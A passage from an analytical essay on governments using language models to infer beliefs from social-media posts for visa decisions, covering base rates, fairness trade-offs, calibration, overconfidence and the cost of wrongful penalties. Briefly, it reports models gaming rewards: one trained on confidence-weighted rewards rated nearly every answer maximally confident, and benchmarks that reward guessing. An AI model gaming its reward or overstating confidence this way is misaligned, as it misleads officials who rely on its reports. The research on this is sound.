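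Researchers can measure how far the errors overlap, though nobody seems to have done so for models that infer beliefs. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) did it for software that detects AI-written text, in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*. They built 23 detectors, each set to wrongly flag 1% of abstracts written by people, and counted an abstract as flagged if any detector flagged it. The combined rate of wrong flags would have been 1% if all the detectors had made the same errors, and about 21% if their errors had been unrelated. It was 11.9%, a little over halfway between.

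Those were different detectors reading the same texts, while an agency would mostly have one model reading new texts. If Ines stops posting and the model stays the same, it will probably return the same answer every month. If she keeps writing, or the agency switches to a new model, new errors will appear and the total will climb. Even a better model therefore adds some wrong flags, unless the agency deletes the old model's flags.

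An agency could instead require flags in, say, 12 of the 24 months. This would remove nearly all wrong flags if the errors were unrelated from month to month. It would not remove wrong flags that recur every month, such as when a model consistently misreads an idiom that a person uses constantly.

Rules that add up many weak signals can flag innocent people even when each signal rarely matches by chance. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, describes a system that checks each person against 1,000 indicators and flags anyone who matches at least 15. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each indicator and a 0.0226% chance of matching at least 15, so the system would flag about 226 people in a city of a million innocent people. The chance of matching 15 indicators named in advance is far smaller, about 3 in 10³⁵, but the system accepts any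 15 of the 1,000.

In this example, innocent people match five indicators on average. Someone who leaves twice as much data matches ten on average and has about an 8.3% chance of reaching 15, roughly 370 times the ordinary risk. A person who writes a lot online, or whom an agency watches more closely, could be in that position without being any more likely to hold the belief.

### Two groups with different base rates

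Suppose 2% of one group and 10% of another hold the belief, and that the agency wants its flags to be equally trustworthy for both. It arranges for the model to have 60% precision and 70% sensitivity in each group. The formula for the false-positive rate then leaves no choice about the rest:

| Base rate | People in group | Right flags | Wrong flags | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10,000 | 140 | 93 | 0.95% |
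| 10% | 10,000 | 700 | 467 | 5.2% |

An innocent person in the second group is more than five times as likely to be flagged as an innocent person in the first.

The agency could instead require equal false-positive rates. If the model flags 0.95% of the people in each group who don't hold the belief and 70% of those who do, its precision is 60% in the first group and 89% in the second. A flag is then more likely to be wrong in the first group, which gives the people flagged there grounds for complaint.

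This conflict became famous through COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. The developer, Northpointe, answered that about the same share of high-risk defendants in each group did reoffend. Chouldechova showed that both could be right. Because 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the data reoffended, any cutoff that made that share equal had to give unequal error rates.

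Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a broader version for scores expressed as probabilities. Their proof concerns three conditions. A score of 30% should mean a 30% chance of having the trait in each group. People without the trait should get the same average score in every group, and the same should hold for people with the trait. No method can meet all three conditions unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, and a method can come close only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

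Which measure should be equal across groups depends partly on whether a person has been flagged yet. Before Ines is flagged, the false-positive rate is her risk of being flagged if she doesn't hold the belief. Once she has been flagged, precision determines how much the flag should count against her. Where flags lead to penalties, I think it matters more to equalise the false-positive rate, because it describes what happens to people who have done nothing to attract attention. But an agency that does this must tell its operators that flags are less reliable for some groups than for others.

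The COMPAS researchers could count who reoffended. An agency that infers beliefs may have no such record to check against, so it may not notice that its own model created a difference between groups. Suppose exactly 1% of each of two groups holds a belief, and a model detects it with 80% sensitivity. Suppose also that the model has the two false-positive rates from the GLM hate-speech test, 3.6% for the first group and 10.4% for the second. It would flag 4.4% of the first group and 11.1% of the second. An official who saw that the second group's rate was two and a half times as high could reasonably infer that the belief is more common there, and so put more trust in each flag on its members. But only 7% of the flags in the second group would be right, compared with 18% in the first.

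## Calibration: what a model's stated confidence is worth

The model that flagged Ines rated its confidence in its answer 4 out of 5. An official can correctly read that as an 80% chance that she sympathises with the group only if about 80% of all the answers the model rates 4 are right. This match between confidence and results is called calibration. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the usual definition, which is that a model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level p, an answer with that confidence has probability p of being correct.

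### Checking confidence against results

Suppose an agency tests a model on 1,000 people whose beliefs it knows, and sorts the answers by confidence. These numbers are invented.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right answers | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 130 | 65% | 5 points too low |
| 70% | 200 | 140 | 70% | None |
| 80% | 300 | 225 | 75% | 5 points too high |
| 90% | 300 | 240 | 80% | 10 points too high |

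The model's average confidence is 77% and it is right 73.5% of the time, a gap of 3.5 points. But at 90% confidence, where an official is most likely to act, the gap is 10 points.

Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps without letting high and low ones cancel, and gives each level weight according to its number of answers:

ECE = sum over levels of (answers at that level ÷ all answers) × |share right − confidence|

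Here it is 0.2 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.3 × 10, or 5.5 percentage points.

The Brier score works on each answer separately, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

Brier score = average of (confidence − result)²

Lower scores are better. A right answer given at 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the total and a wrong one adds 0.81, so confident mistakes raise the score sharply. A model that gave 50% every time would score 0.25, and the model in the table scores 0.196.

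A model's confidence can be well calibrated and still not help officials decide which flags to doubt. If the model gave exactly 73.5% to every answer, its ECE would be zero and its Brier score would improve slightly, to 0.195, but officials would have no reason to doubt one flag more than another. Testers therefore also need to check whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 50% means that confidence is no better than chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

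### A stated number, a token probability or a count

The prompt in Ines's case asked for a number, and the model wrote one as it writes any other text. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, tested this way of asking for confidence on science questions from high-school to expert level. GPT-4o got 95% of the high-school biology questions right and 35% of the expert chemistry questions. Its calibration error rose from 3 points to 49 because its confidence fell far less than its accuracy. When the researchers instead asked, in a separate prompt, how many of the questions the model could answer, the error on the chemistry questions was 16 points.

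Stated confidence also changes for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Xu and colleagues got higher confidence when their prompts referred to an expert rather than a layman, although accuracy was about the same. An agency whose prompt begins "You are an expert on extremism" may therefore get more confident flags that are no more accurate. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that stated confidence also changed with the wording of the request for it, though less so in larger models.

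A program can read a model's token probabilities instead of its stated confidence. Before writing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gives "yes" 45%, "no" 15%, and the remaining 40% to words the prompt didn't allow, its confidence in "yes" is 45 out of 60, or 75%. For Meta's Llama 3, Xu and colleagues measured an average calibration error of 27 points with stated numbers and under 20 with token probabilities. But Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations*, point out that most of the strongest commercial models don't give customers access to these probabilities, so an agency that rents one may have only the stated number.

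The operator can also run the same prompt ten times and use the share of flags as the confidence, so eight flags would give 80%. This measures how consistent the model is, and a model can consistently repeat the same wrong answer. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) uses the term "self-consistent error" for a wrong answer that a model repeats in all of 15 further runs. Desai and colleagues found the same problem when a model named the wrong author five times out of five.

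*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared stated confidence with agreement between runs in models that write out long reasoning before answering. With two runs, agreement had an AUC of 70.5% on mathematics and 63.3% on the humanities, and stated confidence did better on both. Averaging stated confidence over eight runs rather than using one raised its AUC by 10.1 points on mathematics but only 4.1 on the humanities, which are probably closer to judging a stranger's beliefs.

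### Three exam answers and six models

In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Brianne Lee (2026) asked six models to match three students' exam answers to their writers, with a confidence from 0 to 100. The writers were a male student of 17, a woman of 28 and a man of 45. Theirs were three of the handwritten answers to an extra-credit question on a community college biology final, "What is happiness? Are you happy?" Lee ran 1,081 sessions in July 2026 and scored 3,225 responses.

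The answers don't fit age stereotypes. The 17-year-old wrote, in formal prose, that happiness "has numerous interpretations depending on the person" and was unsure of being happy. The 45-year-old joked about wanting season tickets for ice hockey. A model guessing at random would match a third of the answers to their writers on average. In the last column, the models had no list of writers and had to estimate the 17-year-old's age, either within three years or with a range that included 17.

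| Model | Answers matched correctly | Average stated confidence | 17-year-old's answer matched to an adult | 17-year-old's age right without a list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 8% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 29% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 50% | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 81% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 81% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 90% | 0% |

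Grok, GPT-4o and DeepSeek did about as well as guessing, or worse, though their average confidence was between 73% and 88%. Even the models that matched well did poorly without the list of writers, so part of their success must have come from ruling out the other two. An agency that prompts a model to choose between two parties gives it the same kind of help, and may overestimate its ability.

GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence (64%) nearly matched its accuracy (63%), but it was no more confident when it was right than when it was wrong. Lee calculated the correlation between confidence and correctness for each model, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Only Fable 5 had a clearly positive correlation, and it was weak, at 0.12. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek were close to zero. Gemini (−0.14), Grok (−0.21) and GPT-4o (−0.27) tended to be more confident when they were wrong. If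 an agency used one of those three and sent only the low-confidence answers for human review, it would tend to review the answers that were more likely to be right.

The accuracy of the best model, Fable 5, fell from 94% to 69% when Lee introduced the texts as coming from "a community-college biology final". Calling them "a written survey" did not change its accuracy. Telling the models in one added sentence that writers may adapt their style to their audience raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 63% to 84% but had no detectable effect on the three weakest models. Ines's file would contain much stronger labels than the name of an exam, including her nationality.

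The study uses only three texts, on one subject and in one language. The 1,081 sessions repeat those texts, so they show in detail how six models handled three answers but can't give an error rate for anyone else's writing. Lee presents the work as a case study and did not test how well people do the same task. The students' signed originals were later lost, so the ages depend on Lee's record.

### Why confidence sometimes does follow accuracy

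Larger tests found a useful relation between stated confidence and accuracy. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-4o's guesses about party affiliation were near chance when it was least confident and much more accurate when it was most confident. In Desai and colleagues' authorship tests, the Claude models were right more often than their confidence implied, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 43% confidence and was right about 5% of the time.

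One difference is the choice of texts. Thousands of ordinary posts vary in how many clues they contain, and a model can be more confident about a post on abortion than about one on gardening. The exam answers all contained a clue, and in the most important case that clue was misleading. Confidence probably reflects how closely a text resembles the writing a model associates with a certain kind of person. For most people that resemblance is a fair guide, so higher confidence goes with higher accuracy across a large sample. But when a teenager writes formally, or a student quotes a slogan to mock it, a strong resemblance to the wrong kind of writer produces a confident mistake. None of these studies tested that explanation directly, but if it is right, high confidence gives the least protection to the people a model is most likely to flag wrongly.

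Calibration also depends on the task. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option its user lists. Its vendor describes it as calibrated. The calibration error of Jev and the other models without task-specific training was at most 2 points on requests to a digital assistant, such as a question about a bank balance, but between 21 and 34 points on hate speech. Jev gave a confidence of 90% or more to 45.5% of the hate-speech examples and was right on 67.4% of those. An agency that trusted the vendor's description would expect at most one in ten of these answers to be wrong, but about one in three was.

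### How training changes confidence

Much of the overconfidence comes from the last stages of training. Before that, in pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word, and its training loss is lowest when its probabilities match how often each word occurs. If 70% of the people who write a certain kind of comment hold a belief, the model minimises its loss by giving "yes" a probability of 70%, which is also the calibrated answer.

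Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that earn a reward. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one nothing, answering "yes" every time earns 0.7 points on average, more than any mixture of "yes" and "no". Training therefore keeps pushing the probability of "yes" towards 100%, although "yes" is still right only 70% of the time. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) derives this overconfidence from the structure of rewards that score whole answers only as right or wrong.

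Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, found the pattern in open models, whose token probabilities tended to be close to 0 or 1. They then retrained Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, on examples with known answers. Its average calibration error across seven tasks fell from 0.163 to 0.034, and its AUC rose from 81% to 88%.

Developers can also change the reward. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), small models became most overconfident when the reward depended on correctness alone, and a reward based on the Brier score produced good calibration. Such a reward may reduce accuracy. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* reports that giving a Brier reward more weight traded accuracy for calibration instead of improving both. Better prompts are less effective. *Uncertainty Quantification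 for LLM Agents* (2026), a review, concludes that prompting alone doesn't consistently remove overconfidence, though combining stated confidence with repeated runs can help.

Retraining a model on the exact task can work very well. Schwager and colleagues studied readers of RTL.lu, a Luxembourgish news site where people can like or dislike each other's comments. Their models read between 3 and 72 of a person's earlier reactions and predicted the next one, and the researchers used the token probabilities as the measure of confidence. The test covered 13,759 reactions by 783 people. The researchers compared the models with a simple formula that used only the share of a person's past reactions that were likes.

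| Method | Right | Average confidence when wrong | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of past likes | 59.0% | 63% | 0.064 | 0.248 |
| Ministral 3 8B, unmodified | 53.6% | 72% | 0.200 | 0.294 |
| Ministral 3 8B, retrained | 75.8% | 66% | 0.006 | 0.162 |

Without retraining, this small open model from Mistral was less accurate than the formula and worse calibrated. Its average confidence was 75% on right answers and 72% on wrong ones, so its confidence was almost useless for telling them apart. An even smaller version was less accurate but better calibrated. Retraining on 57,185 reactions by other readers of the site nearly eliminated the calibration error.

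An agency looking for supporters of a banned group can't easily copy that remedy. It would need thousands of people whose allegiance it already knew, and prompting a ready-made model had seemed to make such data unnecessary. The retrained model's calibration was also tested only on readers of one news site.

### Letting a model decline to answer

A prompt can allow the answer "unknown", and an operator can discard answers below a chosen confidence. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did both in *CONF-PROFILE*, with data from the Chinese video app Douyin. They used what people watched, searched for and posted to infer six traits, including age, occupation and education, but not beliefs. They tested the results on 1,000 users who had confirmed their details in a questionnaire.

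To make training data, the researchers ran the model DeepSeek-R1 ten times on each of 10,000 other users. Each run gave a trait and a confidence from 1 to 5, and the researchers kept the trait with the highest total confidence. The totals ran from 10 to 50, and the researchers split them into five groups of about equal size to get new confidence levels. This step, which they call calibration, only makes the levels about equally common. A 5 then means that an answer was among the most confident fifth. Finding out how often a 5 is right requires a test against known answers.

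The researchers trained a smaller model to copy these results, then used reinforcement learning with larger rewards for more confident answers. One version weighted the rewards by confidence levels fixed in advance, and the other by the confidence the model gave during training.

| Lowest confidence accepted | Precision, fixed weights | Recall, fixed weights | Precision, model's own confidence | Recall, model's own confidence |
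|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.8% | 84.5% | 61.4% | 95.1% |
| 3 | 69.4% | 61.8% | 61.6% | 94.5% |
| 5 | 77.1% | 30.4% | 61.9% | 91.9% |

With fixed weights, a stricter confidence threshold improves precision but discards most of the answers. When the model could get more reward by stating more confidence, it learned to rate nearly every answer 5, and the threshold stopped working. Even with fixed weights, 23% of the answers rated 5, the highest level, are wrong, so an agency that needed 95% precision could not get it by raising the threshold.

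Language models tend to answer when they should decline. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the way developers score them. Most popular benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. On a test of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini by answering almost everything, although it was wrong more than three-quarters of the time and GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors. On AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark cited in *EARS* (2026), even strong reasoning models often answered when they should have declined.

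Kalai and colleagues propose putting the penalty for errors in the prompt. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and declining earns 0, then a model that is right with probability p expects p − (1 − p) × L points from answering. That is more than zero only when

p > L ÷ (1 + L)

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and not answering earns 0, answering is worthwhile only when the probability of being correct is above 75%. An agency could write this rule into its prompt, but the rule would work only if the model's estimate of that probability were calibrated for the belief being inferred.

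Some newer models decline more often. In Brianne Lee's study, GPT-5.6 Sol refused to match the writers in 15 sessions, and some of the refusals included the claim that nobody can reliably infer age or gender from an anonymous text. GPT-4o, which the same company released two years earlier, never refused. But 12 of the 15 refusals came when the prompt mentioned the college exam. The texts were the same in every session, so the refusals depended more on the setting than on the amount of evidence.

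### When 90% becomes 8%

Suppose an agency overcomes all these problems, and the model's 90% answers are right exactly 90% of the time on a test in which half the people hold the belief. On that test, a flag at 90% confidence raises the odds that a person holds the belief from even to 9 to 1, so it multiplies the odds by 9. In a population where 1% hold the belief, the odds start at 1 to 99 and the flag raises them to 9 to 99, a probability of 8.3%.

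The general correction is:

corrected odds = stated odds × (base-rate odds in the new population ÷ base-rate odds in the test)

| Confidence, calibrated at a 50% base rate | Where 10% hold the belief | Where 1% do | Where 0.1% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 92% | 50% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 91% | 50% |

The correction assumes that people who hold the belief write the same way in both populations, and that people who don't hold it also write the same way in both. If real supporters on student visas write more guardedly than the supporters in the test, the corrected figure will also be wrong.

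Adjusting a model's confidence to a different base rate also requires knowing the base rate that the confidence assumes. For a classifier trained on labelled examples, that is the share of each label in the training data. A ready-made model used only with prompts has no such share, so Iqbal and colleagues substituted the average of the model's predictions over unlabelled texts. This average was close to the true shares for digital-assistant requests but far off for hate speech. Correcting Jev's hate-speech probabilities this way removed only 1.8 of about 28 points of calibration error. Adjusting them with labelled examples removed far more.

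Their paper also gives a reason to think the base rate doesn't explain all of the calibration error. When they randomly changed the mix of categories 50 times, Jev's calibration worsened significantly more than a trained classifier's on only one of five datasets, and they concluded that the error already present before any change mattered more. Most of those changes were much milder than a fall from 50% to 1%, however. An agency using a ready-made model would probably face both the existing error and the effect of a lower base rate. If a belief model's 90% flags were right only 67% of the time on a balanced test, as Jev's were for hate speech, only about 2% of those flags would be right in a population where 1% hold the belief.

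### Fluent explanations

A model can give reasons along with its confidence. For Ines, it might write that she quotes the group's slogan and repeatedly condemns the other side's bombing. Both statements are true, but they would be equally true of a supporter. An explanation is evidence for a flag only if correct flags come with convincing explanations more often than wrong ones do. A model asked to explain will produce a fluent paragraph either way, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

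After each matching session in three of the test conditions, Brianne Lee told the models who had written what and asked them to explain their choices. DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations. In 68 of 114, it used the word "stereotype" or a related word, often about its own reasoning. It was also the least accurate and most confident of the six models. The sessions were separate, so it couldn't learn from these explanations, but a model can evidently describe a bias clearly without avoiding it.

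Readers still find explanations convincing. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found in an experiment with 308 people that explanations made them rely more on a model's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports the same for people who could not check the answer, and calls explanations "persuasive but not informative".

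*LLM4Trust* (2026) found that when 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about whom to trust, a model's explanations raised their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. This is expected if the model is usually right, because explanations that draw people towards its answers will then improve their results. Where most flags are wrong, such explanations would make an official's decisions worse.

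Explanations can still help a reader who looks for faults in them. Participants in the study by Kim and colleagues relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself or when the answer came with sources. In Ines's case the useful source would be a link to the original thread.

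## What a wrongful penalty costs and how sure a decision must be

Even if the agency corrects its model's confidence for the base rate and gets an accurate probability that Ines supports the militant group, an official still has to decide whether that probability is high enough to cancel her visa. The decision depends on how much good a correct penalty would do and how much harm a wrongful one would do, and the model can't supply either number.

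### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that a person holds the belief. Let B be the benefit of penalising someone who holds it, compared with leaving that person alone, and C the harm of penalising someone who doesn't. If an official penalises many people who all have the same p, a share p of the penalties each bring B and the rest each cost C. The penalties do more good than harm only if

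p × B > (1 − p) × C

Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (B + C) > C, so

p > C ÷ (C + B)

This has the same form as the rule for when a model should answer rather than decline. Only the ratio of C to B matters, so an official who can't assign a value to a visa may still be able to say whether wrongly cancelling one is twice or ten times as bad as missing a supporter.

The best-known ratio comes from the English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. At ten to one, a decision-maker must be at least 91% sure of guilt (10 ÷ 11) before imposing a penalty. Teichman (2018) quotes stricter versions, including Benjamin Franklin's hundred to one and, for executions, the medieval philosopher Maimonides' thousand to one.

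An agency can also express the threshold as a required likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of evidence it needs. *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules* (Kaplow, 2013) restates various legal standards in this way. The required ratio is C ÷ B multiplied by the number of people without the belief for each person with it. At a base rate of 1% and Blackstone's ratio, that is 10 × 99, or 990. The 80%/20% model has a likelihood ratio of 4, and the 99%/1% model has 99.

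| Harm of a wrongful penalty, compared with the benefit of a correct one | Threshold | Likelihood ratio needed at a 1% base rate | At a 0.1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fiftieth | 2% | 2 | 20 |
| Equal | 50% | 99 | 999 |
| Ten times (Blackstone) | 91% | 990 | 9,990 |
| A hundred times (Franklin) | 99% | 9,900 | 99,900 |

The first row could describe closer scrutiny, since Ines loses almost nothing if an official checks her original thread and closes the file. A flag from the 80%/20% model raises the probability that she supports the group to 3.9%, which is above the 2% threshold and so justifies reading the thread. Detention probably belongs in the last row, where 3.9% is 95 percentage points below the threshold. An agency that sets one confidence cutoff for every use of its model will therefore set it far too high for some decisions or far too low for others.

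### How firm is 91%?

*Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (Jellema, 2025) points out that a 91% threshold based on Blackstone's ratio won't produce ten missed cases for every wrongful penalty, because the mix of errors also depends on how many of the accused are guilty and how good the evidence is. The ratio makes more sense as a judgement about how much worse a wrongful penalty is than a missed case.

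Even then, the ratio covers only the two errors. B and C also depend on the value of getting a case right, because each is the difference between a right and a wrong outcome. One proposal that Jellema describes scores a correct conviction at 1, a correct acquittal at 0, a wrongful acquittal at −1 and a wrongful conviction at −10. B is then 2, C is 10, and the threshold is 83%. With other reasonable scores that keep the ten-to-one ratio between errors, the threshold can be anywhere from 55% to 95%.

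People also disagree about the ratio. Jellema cites a survey about restraints in psychiatric hospitals, in which the median former patient thought one needless restraint was as bad as 141 failures to restrain someone who needed it. The median doctor thought one such failure was as bad as seven needless restraints. If we ignore the value of correct decisions, those answers imply thresholds of 99.3% and 12.5%. Visa officers and foreign students might well disagree as much, and an agency that never states its ratio leaves each official to apply their own.

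### What a wrongly penalised person loses

Two arrests in 2025 show how large C can be. Rümeysa Öztürk, a graduate student at Tufts University, had co-written an article in the student newspaper criticising the university's response to student resolutions on Israel and Palestine. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, represents three labour unions suing the government. According to its complaint (EFF, 2026), a State Department official noted that immigration agencies had supplied no evidence that Öztürk was antisemitic or supported terrorists. The department revoked her visa anyway, and masked agents handcuffed her in the street in March 2025. A Department of Homeland Security (DHS) spokesperson said investigators had found that she supported Hamas, but in February 2026 her lawyers reported that an immigration judge had ruled that the government hadn't shown she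 was deportable.

Agents arrested Mohsen Mahdawi, a Palestinian student at Columbia University, at his citizenship interview, minutes after he passed the test. The government also lost its deportation case against him. Each of their cases went through a federal trial court, an appeals court and an immigration court, and lasted about ten months. Analysts had collected the evidence against them, so the cases don't show how often a language model would make such a mistake, but they give an idea of what a person has to go through to reverse one. Both had lawyers and a great deal of publicity, and Ines might have neither.

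Jellema lists the harms of preventive detention, including lost liberty, damage to career, relationships and health, and the injustice of treating someone as dangerous who isn't. Only the injustice is specific to mistakes. People the agency has judged correctly also suffer the other harms, so these must be subtracted from B. A harsher penalty can therefore raise the threshold in two ways, by increasing C and by reducing B.

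Making a penalty easier to reverse lowers the certainty a decision needs. Regular reviews of detention reduce the harm of wrongful detention, as Jellema notes, because a court can correct the mistake sooner. If Ines could stay enrolled while she appealed, C would be smaller and the agency could reasonably act on weaker evidence.

Relatives and friends may also lose some freedom to speak. EFF writes that US agents have previously held visa holders responsible for what their social media contacts posted. So an American with a sister on a student visa has a reason to keep quiet, even though Americans don't need visas to live in the US.

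### People who were never flagged

When people avoid lawful speech or reading because they fear punishment, lawyers call it a chilling effect. It is harder to measure than an arrest, since it consists of things people didn't do.

One way to measure whether surveillance deters people is to count what they read. Penney's *Chilling Effects* compared traffic to Wikipedia articles on sensitive subjects before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks publicized mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency, and found an immediate, statistically significant drop. A 2016 summary, also titled *Chilling Effects*, from Citizen Lab, the research centre where Penney was a fellow, puts the drop at nearly 30% for articles about terrorist groups and their methods. The drop was larger for topics that survey respondents had rated as especially private.

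These are records of what people did, so they are better evidence than answers to a questionnaire. But the effect may fade. Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* notes that the dip in an earlier study of Google searches lasted only a few months. Posting under a name that an agency can trace also seems riskier than reading an encyclopedia.

People can censor themselves even when no one is penalized. Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, interviewed 30 American scientists and surveyed 82 whose research grants had been publicly attacked as a waste of money. The funding agency defended every grant and withdrew none. But about half of the sample said they now removed potentially controversial words from grant applications, and a quarter had dropped whole topics.

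The most detailed figures about the current US programme come from the union surveys in EFF's complaint. Over 1,000 members of the United Auto Workers, which also represents many university employees, answered one of these surveys. They were given a description of government monitoring of noncitizens' social media for disfavoured views and asked whether they already knew about it. Only the 770 who did were asked further questions, and 471 of them (61%) said they had changed their social media activity because of the monitoring.

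| Response to the monitoring | Respondents, of 770 |
|---|---|
| Held back from posting at least once | 384 |
| Removed posts | 178 |
| Deleted an account | 122 |
| Changed willingness to appear in photos or videos others might post | 313 |

Among the 257 respondents who said they were noncitizens, 217 (84%) had changed something, and nearly all of those gave fear of immigration scrutiny as a reason. Among the other 513, most of whom were presumably citizens with no visa to lose, 254 (about half) had also changed something. The share was much lower at the Communications Workers of America, where over 30% of the members who knew about the programme had done so, according to EFF.

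Other surveys found similar or higher rates. AAPI Equity Alliance, an Asian American advocacy coalition, surveyed international students at 36 US institutions and found that 86% had changed or restricted their social media presence. Stop AAPI Hate, which published the same survey, reports that 81% said their physical or mental health had been harmed. A Times Higher Education survey of US academics in April 2025 found that 78% of noncitizens were refraining from social media and that a fifth of all respondents were avoiding certain research topics. The PIE News' *US politics drives international student self-censorship* (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten students in a Berkeley survey were less willing to speak up about immigration, global conflict or US regulations.

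These percentages are probably too high to apply to students or workers in general. People who are worried about a policy have more reason to answer a survey about it, although the most frightened may avoid surveys. Some of the organisations that ran the surveys were campaigning or suing over the policy. The 61% for auto workers covers only those who had heard of the monitoring. If the monitoring led none of the others to change anything, it led fewer than 47% of all respondents to do so. Students in 2025 also had arrests, travel bans and sudden rule changes to worry about, so no survey can isolate the effect of automated inference.

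*Resolving the Ethical Tension* cites an experiment by Bedi in which limits on what people could write in online reviews had little effect, slightly changing style and tone but not content. However, a visa holder may lose a degree, which is a much heavier penalty than losing a review. OPB's *Trump is using immigration policy to suppress speech, lawsuit claims* (2026) describes a professor of the media's role in politics who stopped writing opinion articles and cancelled plans for events about a new book for fear of losing a work visa.

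The threshold rule can take this harm into account. Let s be the harm that each penalty does to people who were never flagged. They react to the news of the penalty whether or not the flag was right, so s reduces B and adds to C:

p × (B − s) > (1 − p) × (C + s), which simplifies to p > (C + s) ÷ (C + B)

At Blackstone's ratio, with B = 1 and C = 10, an s of 0.5 raises the threshold from 91% to 95.5%. An s of 1 raises it to 100%, so no flag that could be wrong would justify a penalty. For example, s would equal 1 if each publicised visa cancellation led 1,000 students to delete lawful posts, and each student's loss were a thousandth of the agency's gain from cancelling a real supporter's visa. Nobody has measured s, but the surveys suggest it isn't zero.

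Officials may count some of this silence as a benefit. When asked about Öztürk's arrest, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said he wanted to send a message to students who take part in such movements. Deterring people from raising money for an armed group would be a benefit, but according to EFF, union members most often changed content that criticized the Trump administration or its policies.

### What a correct penalty achieves

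So far B has simply been a positive number. Whether it is one depends on an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. The model's flags, together with any other evidence, are right often enough to pass the threshold.
2. People who hold the belief are more likely to do serious harm, and the penalty prevents some of it.
3. No milder measure would prevent nearly as much.
4. The state is entitled to penalise a person for holding the belief.
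5. So the state may penalise the people its model flags.

No published result for inferring unstated beliefs comes near a likelihood ratio of 990, so the first premise currently fails for severe penalties at low base rates. But models are improving quickly, and an agency can combine a model's flag with independent evidence. An objection based only on today's error rates could no longer hold within a few years.

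The benefit of penalising a supporter (B) is the harm of an attack, multiplied by the chance that this supporter would take part in one and by the chance that the penalty would stop it. Suppose, for illustration, that preventing one attack does as much good as 1,000 wrongful visa cancellations do harm, that one supporter in 1,000 would ever take part in an attack, and that cancelling the visa stops half of those attacks. B is then half the harm of a wrongful cancellation (C), so cancelling is justified only if the person is at least 67% likely to be a supporter. At a base rate of 1%, the evidence needs a likelihood ratio of 198 to reach that threshold. If investigators found that a particular supporter had bought explosives, and so put the chance of an attack at one in two, B would be 250 times C and the threshold would fall to 0.4%. The purchase would then matter far more than the belief,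 and it would be grounds for an arrest whatever the buyer believed.

B also shrinks when an agency widens the category to get more accurate flags, because penalising people who merely oppose a war prevents almost nothing. Officials can also use evidence for a wide category to support a finding about a narrow one in the same case. According to EFF's complaint, analysts concluded that Badar Khan Suri, a researcher at Georgetown University, "appears to post pro-Palestinian content". The decision to deport him cited a finding that he was "actively supporting Hamas terrorism". An official who weighed the benefit of removing a Hamas supporter would have been relying on evidence of a much more common and less dangerous opinion.

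Governments also change their minds about which beliefs are dangerous. Americans for Responsible Innovation says that in 2021 the US Postal Service used AI tools to track right-leaning accounts that discussed protests against lockdowns and 5G. In 2025, the State Department was focusing on students who criticised Israel.

On the third premise, a penalty should be compared with the next mildest measure rather than with doing nothing. Suppose interviewing a flagged student and checking for ties to the group would achieve 80% of what cancelling the visa would. Cancelling then adds only the remaining 20%, so a ten-to-one ratio becomes about fifty to one, and the certainty required to cancel rises from 91% to 98%.

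### When the law protects the belief

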